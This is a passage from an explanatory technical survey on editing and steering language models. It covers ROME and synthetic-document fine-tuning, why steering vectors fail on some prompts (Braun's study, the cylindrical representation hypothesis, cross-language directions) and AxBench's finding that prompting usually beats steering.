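Both kinds of model learned the new husband almost perfectly. The models without the reversal curse also updated most of the related facts and kept unrelated ones better, while the models with the curse updated almost no related facts. Across the models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy accounted for about 94% of the variation in how well edits carried over to related facts (R² = 0.939). However, if most models either have the bilinear structure or lack it, a high R² mainly reflects the gap between the two groups. Weight decay might also have improved both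 the structure and the edits without one causing the other.

Edits worked best in layers 1–4, earlier than the layers where the bilinear structure was strongest (6–9). This makes sense if later layers build that structure from the edited information, because an early change would then also reach related facts.

Nishi and colleagues' model could infer reverse facts almost perfectly before the edit, but ROME still ruined it, so a good structure isn't enough to prevent damage. The two studies differ in editing method, model size and type of fact, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results. One could find out by using ROME on the families and fine-tuning on the rings. Kim and colleagues also haven't shown that large language models trained on ordinary text have a bilinear structure.

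### Writing the new relation into documents

Another approach, *synthetic-document fine-tuning*, is to write many documents in which the new fact is true, usually with the help of a language model, and fine-tune on them. Documents that make Japan an ally of Brazil might include a news report about a treaty, an encyclopedia entry on each country, and an interview with a minister. Nishi and colleagues list this method among the promising alternatives to ROME and its successors, citing 2025 work by Wang, Griffin and others, but they didn't test it on their rings.

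The main advantage of documents is that they can state an edit's consequences. An entry on Brazil can list Japan among its allies, which avoids the reversal curse without requiring the model to infer anything. Kim and colleagues mention a related remedy, in which a language model writes out the reversed facts for training. But documents can't cover everything, and the model would still have to infer the consequences they leave out. RippleEdits alone has around 20 questions per edit.

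Training the model on the new relation will probably also move the two countries closer together, because their names will occur together more often and share more contexts. In Schuster and colleagues' experiments with word embeddings, that was enough to move words closer.

Writing documents and fine-tuning a model on them takes far more work than solving ROME's formula for one fact. Fine-tuning can also damage other knowledge. In the test with 10,000 facts, ordinary fine-tuning made GPT-J's text so repetitive that Meng and colleagues called it a complete failure at generating text. That training used short statements, and varied documents may do less harm. A fair comparison would give the same model the same new relation by both methods, then check the reverse relation, its other consequences, and unrelated facts about both countries.

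## Why does the same shift work in one context and fail in another?

Steering is easier to apply and undo than editing a model's weights, but it can fail on many inputs even when it works on average. For example, a vector that makes a model less patient on average may make it more patient on a third of the questions. There are several possible causes, some with much better evidence than others.

### An average that doesn't fit its members

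Joschka Braun looked for the causes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023. The tests covered 36 behaviours, each with its own set of two-choice questions. One set tests for impatience, for example by offering $10 now or $100 in a week. The procedure for each behaviour was:

1. Run the model on 250 questions, once with each answer filled in, and record the hidden states at the answer in layer 13.
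2. Subtract the two hidden states to get a difference vector Δ_i for each question, and average these to get the steering vector s.
3. Add s at layer 13 while the model answers 500 other questions. If z⁺ is the score of the answer that shows the behaviour and z⁻ the score of the other answer, the effect on a question is

$$\Delta m = (z^+ - z^-)_{\text{steered}} - (z^+ - z^-)_{\text{unsteered}}$$

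For about a third of all questions, Δm was negative, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and 50% is about what we'd expect from a push in an arbitrary direction. For the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, the average effect was 2.1 to 3.2, depending on which prompts were used to build the vector. That is enough to raise the probability of the intended answer from 50% to roughly 90–96%. Even for these behaviours, steering had the opposite effect on 9.5–22.5% of the questions.

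Averaging the difference vectors of several questions can produce a shift that moves one of those questions in the wrong direction. Suppose three questions have the difference vectors (2, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 1). Their average, (1, 0.33), has a negative dot product with (−1, 1), so adding it pushes the third question away from the intended answer.

Braun tested whether this kind of disagreement predicts failure, using two measures. *Directional agreement* is the average cosine between the difference vectors and s. *Separability* is how far apart the hidden states for the two answers lie along s, relative to their spread:

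$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

If the averages μ₊ and μ₋ are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap a lot. Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of either measure correlated with larger effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way, all statistically significant.

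We can roughly estimate how much the difference vectors vary in direction by comparing their lengths with the length of s. Their average projection onto s equals the length of s, so if they are all equally long, their average cosine with s is the length of s divided by their own length. The difference vectors were about twice as long as s for the most steerable behaviours and over four times as long for the least steerable ones, which implies average cosines of around 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively.

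More examples wouldn't solve this. For most behaviours, a vector from 100 questions already had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500, so the average had stabilised, but it didn't represent the individual questions very well.

These measures describe a whole set of questions, so they can indicate that a behaviour will be hard to steer, but not which questions steering will fail on. They also may not work everywhere. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bas and Novak in which separability didn't consistently match steering success.

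### The prompt changes the direction

The vector for a behaviour depends on the prompts used to build it. Braun built each vector in seven ways, using different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors built in different ways for the same behaviour had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. The cosines were lowest between vectors from prompts with a filled-in answer and vectors from prompts without one. This makes sense because the model has just read an answer in the first case and is about to choose one in the second. The "direction for impatience" therefore depends on what the model is doing at the token where we look for it.

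None of the seven methods for building the steering vector clearly beat the others, and each moved 29–43% of the questions the wrong way. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one method were usually hard to steer with the others, with correlations often above 0.8. The methods agreed much less on individual questions, and some pairs were negatively correlated. So how hard a behaviour is to steer seems to depend on how the model represents it, while which questions fail depends partly on how the vector was built.

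This experiment is also evidence against agreement being the direct cause of success. Instructions made the difference vectors agree much more. With instructions and no filled-in answers, a vector computed from ten examples had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most behaviours. If agreement alone made steering reliable, these vectors should have worked better, but they didn't. Presumably the same instruction adds much the same difference to every pair, which tells us little about how the model represents the behaviour without an instruction. However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because all the test questions used the format of the simplest method. Braun accepts that the results are correlational, and suggests that a consistent linear representation of the behaviour may cause both the agreement and the successful steering.

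The prompt also matters when we apply the vector. Braun describes earlier tests by Tan and colleagues (2024), who added instructions for or against the behaviour to the test questions. Steering consistently had less effect on these questions than on the originals. It carried over best when the model already tended to show the behaviour, which is when we need it least. Tan and colleagues also found that models favour certain answers, such as "Yes" or "A", whatever the question, which explains some of the failures. The behaviours that were hard to steer were mostly the same in both models they tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat.

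Context can make a difference even when the shifted hidden state is the same. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At "bar", the model hasn't read the rest of the sentence, so the hidden state is identical in both. If we shift it towards "friendly", the model will use the same shifted vector when it processes the later tokens, but it will combine that vector with opening hours in one sentence and with metal in the other.

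### Between no effect and nonsense

The effect of a shift isn't proportional to its size. In the example of Japan and Brazil, a move of 40% changed none of the answers and a move of 60% changed them all. If we keep increasing a shift, the hidden state eventually becomes unlike anything the later layers were trained on, and the text becomes incoherent. Steering only works when the shift is large enough to change the answers but small enough to keep the text coherent.

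*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark described below, tested each vector at 14 strengths. With every method, a stronger shift made the model follow the user's instruction less well. In the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, strengthening the shift made the steered concept more prominent in the answers up to a point, then less prominent. In the later layer, the concept mostly kept becoming more prominent.

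The window differs between prompts, and the *cylindrical representation hypothesis* of Gao and colleagues is one account of why. Let r be the model's state for a particular prompt, and r_c the state that would give a fluent answer containing the concept. The ideal shift for this prompt is r_c − r, which forms the axis of the cylinder. A steering vector v averaged over other prompts will usually point somewhat off this axis:

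$$v = v_{\text{axis}} + v_{\perp} + \epsilon$$

Here v_axis points along the axis, v_⊥ lies in a plane perpendicular to it, and ε is a remainder that should matter little. According to the hypothesis, the effect depends on which way v_⊥ points around the axis. In some directions, called *sensitive sectors*, v_⊥ helps the concept appear, and in others it delays or suppresses the concept.

The same shift can work in one context and fail in another because concepts overlap. Suppose the ideal shift (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) for the target concept and (1, −1) for everything else that has to change to keep the answer fluent. A steering vector whose second entry is slightly above 0 adds more of the target concept, and one whose second entry is slightly below 0 adds more of everything else. But from the sum (2, 0) alone, we can't tell whether the target contributed (1, 1) or (1, −1), so we don't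 know which error would help. The same error could therefore have opposite effects on two prompts that need the same shift.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They shrank the off-axis part of each steering vector from full size to zero in 25 steps and tried 25 strengths at each step. With more of the off-axis part, the concept appeared at a lower strength, but the text also broke at a lower strength. Removing that part gave the most stable text, but the concept then needed a higher strength to appear. The off-axis part thus seems to lower both ends of the window.

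They then compared pairs of prompts for the same concept. If the ideal shift determined the response, prompts with similar ideal shifts would show the concept at similar strengths. In Gemma-2B-IT, the correlation was practically zero (−0.034).

The hypothesis predicts no correlation, but finding none is weak evidence for cylinders in particular. We'd also find none if the response depended on something else entirely, or if the language model that judged the answers was too inconsistent. Gao and colleagues found more direct evidence in individual prompts. They optimised vectors of 20 different sizes for one prompt at a time and used them to define an axis and a plane. As they moved further along the axis, the favourable and unfavourable directions around it stayed in much the same places. They report this pattern in several examples, though its form varied between prompts.

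The hypothesis is rather discouraging for anyone who wants to steer a model. Finding the axis requires a state that already gives the desired answer, and Gao and colleagues argue that even someone who has both the axis and the steering vector can't reliably infer the sensitive sectors from them. They think steering can be predicted in aggregate but not for a single prompt, which fits Braun's results quite well.

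### Do later layers undo the shift?

The layers after the shift keep processing the hidden state, and they still have access to the unshifted text around it. Suppose each of four later layers halves the gap between the level of patience in the hidden state and the level implied by the rest of the text. Only a sixteenth of the shift would survive. If the rest of the text had nothing to do with patience, it would not imply a level for the layers to move the hidden state toward, and the whole shift could survive.

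Steering would then be hardest where the context is most explicit. Tan and colleagues' result fits this, because their vectors had less effect when the prompt contained instructions about the behaviour. The result could also have other explanations, such as that a model already told to be impatient may have little room to become more impatient.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, shifts along difference-of-means vectors worked better at earlier layers. They scored 0.30 out of 2 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.18 at layer 20. In Gemma-2-9B they scored 0.32 at layer 20 and 0.16 at layer 31. Since more layers follow an early shift, this suggests that later layers often build on a shift rather than mainly undoing it.

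Both could happen in the same model, for different concepts or prompts. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better when they followed the steering vector through the next few layers, which suggests that how those layers change the vector matters. But none of these experiments shows later layers restoring the original value when steering failed. One could test this by measuring the projection onto the steered direction at every later layer and comparing prompts where steering worked with prompts where it didn't.

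### From one language to another

Models use the same weights for every language, so a shift derived from English text may also affect answers in French. *When Language Representations Interact* computes directions between languages, such as the one from English to French, by averaging the differences between the output vectors of translated words. It covers all 28 pairs of four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B, and whitens the vectors before comparing them.

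Two steps that start from the same language overlap even when the languages' own vectors don't. If English, Spanish and Portuguese have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the steps from English to Spanish and from English to Portuguese have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the English vector. Adding the step to Spanish therefore raises Portuguese relative to English, by half as much as it raises Spanish.

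Most directions that didn't share a language were nearly perpendicular, but we can learn little from this after whitening, as explained earlier. The researchers therefore looked at the exceptions, which followed linguistic similarity. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French Wikipedia texts from Spanish ones, even though it involves neither language. Within a language family, closely related languages also lay nearer to one another.

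When the researchers added the language directions to the models' hidden states, the odds of the target language's words against their translations rose fairly steadily with the strength of the shift. But this gave little control over the text the models generated. One possible reason is that even if a shift makes a French word more likely, the preceding text is still in English, so the most natural continuation is too.

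They infer that a safety filter developed in English might partly carry over to Spanish or Portuguese and work less well in more distant languages. This is plausible, but they didn't apply a filter or a concept shift in one language and measure its effect in another. (English is Germanic, so based on their results we might expect German or Dutch to be affected first.) The separation between languages may not be the main factor, since a model could keep English and French completely separate and still use the same direction for "kind" in both. A more direct test would be steering "winter" towards "kind" in an English prompt and then asking about winter in German.

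### Simply telling the model

Most of these problems disappear if we can put what we want into the prompt. AxBench compares the two approaches. It uses 500 concepts, taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, and two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The test works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 72 responses that contain the concept. The model being tested supplies 72 ordinary responses.
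2. Each method that needs training uses these examples. For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes in front of the user's request.
3. The model answers ten general requests per concept. For the steering vectors, half of the requests serve to choose the best strength and the other half to measure the result.
4. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the request, and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

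$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't score well by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence and ignoring the request.

The table shows the average over two layers per model. It also shows how well the methods *detect* a concept, measured as the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it (0.5 is guessing).

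| Method | Steering, Gemma-2-2B | Steering, Gemma-2-9B | Detection, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT (trained change to the hidden states) | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| LoRA (small set of trained weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and steer) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
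| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting tied for first in the smaller model and was clearly ahead in the larger one. Among the methods that add a single direction, only Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, came close to prompting. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but was almost useless for steering, like some of the vectors Sakata and colleagues tested.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of the labels were poor. They matched features to post tags on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, kept only the best matches, and chose a separate strength for each feature. In Gemma-2-9B, these features scored close to LoRA's AxBench result for several of the sites.

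The improvement is real, but it is weaker evidence about the ranking than it seems. LoRA's score comes from the original concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen's from the new tags, which may be easier. Prompting also scored higher with the tags and stayed ahead. And because they selected the best matches, they tested concepts that have a good feature, while a user may want one that has none. They still see a use for the features in research, but they describe steering with them as "controlled damage" to the model.

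Prompting has an advantage on this benchmark because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The benchmark also tests whether a concept appears in an answer, not whether the model treats two entities as related. The closest comparison for relations is by Cohen and colleagues, who found that telling LLaMA to imagine a new fact worked much better than editing its weights with ROME. If we only want a model to treat Japan as Brazil's ally for one conversation, saying so in the prompt is probably the best method we have. Moving vectors is more useful for learning how the model stores the relation.

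Nearly all the experiments in this section used open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, several of them from 2023 or 2024. No lab seems to have published a comparable test of steering against prompting on one of the leading models of 2026. In AxBench, prompting improved by half from the smaller model to the larger one, while difference-of-means steering didn't improve at all. The gap between prompting and steering might be even wider in the leading models, but two models from the same family are weak evidence for this.
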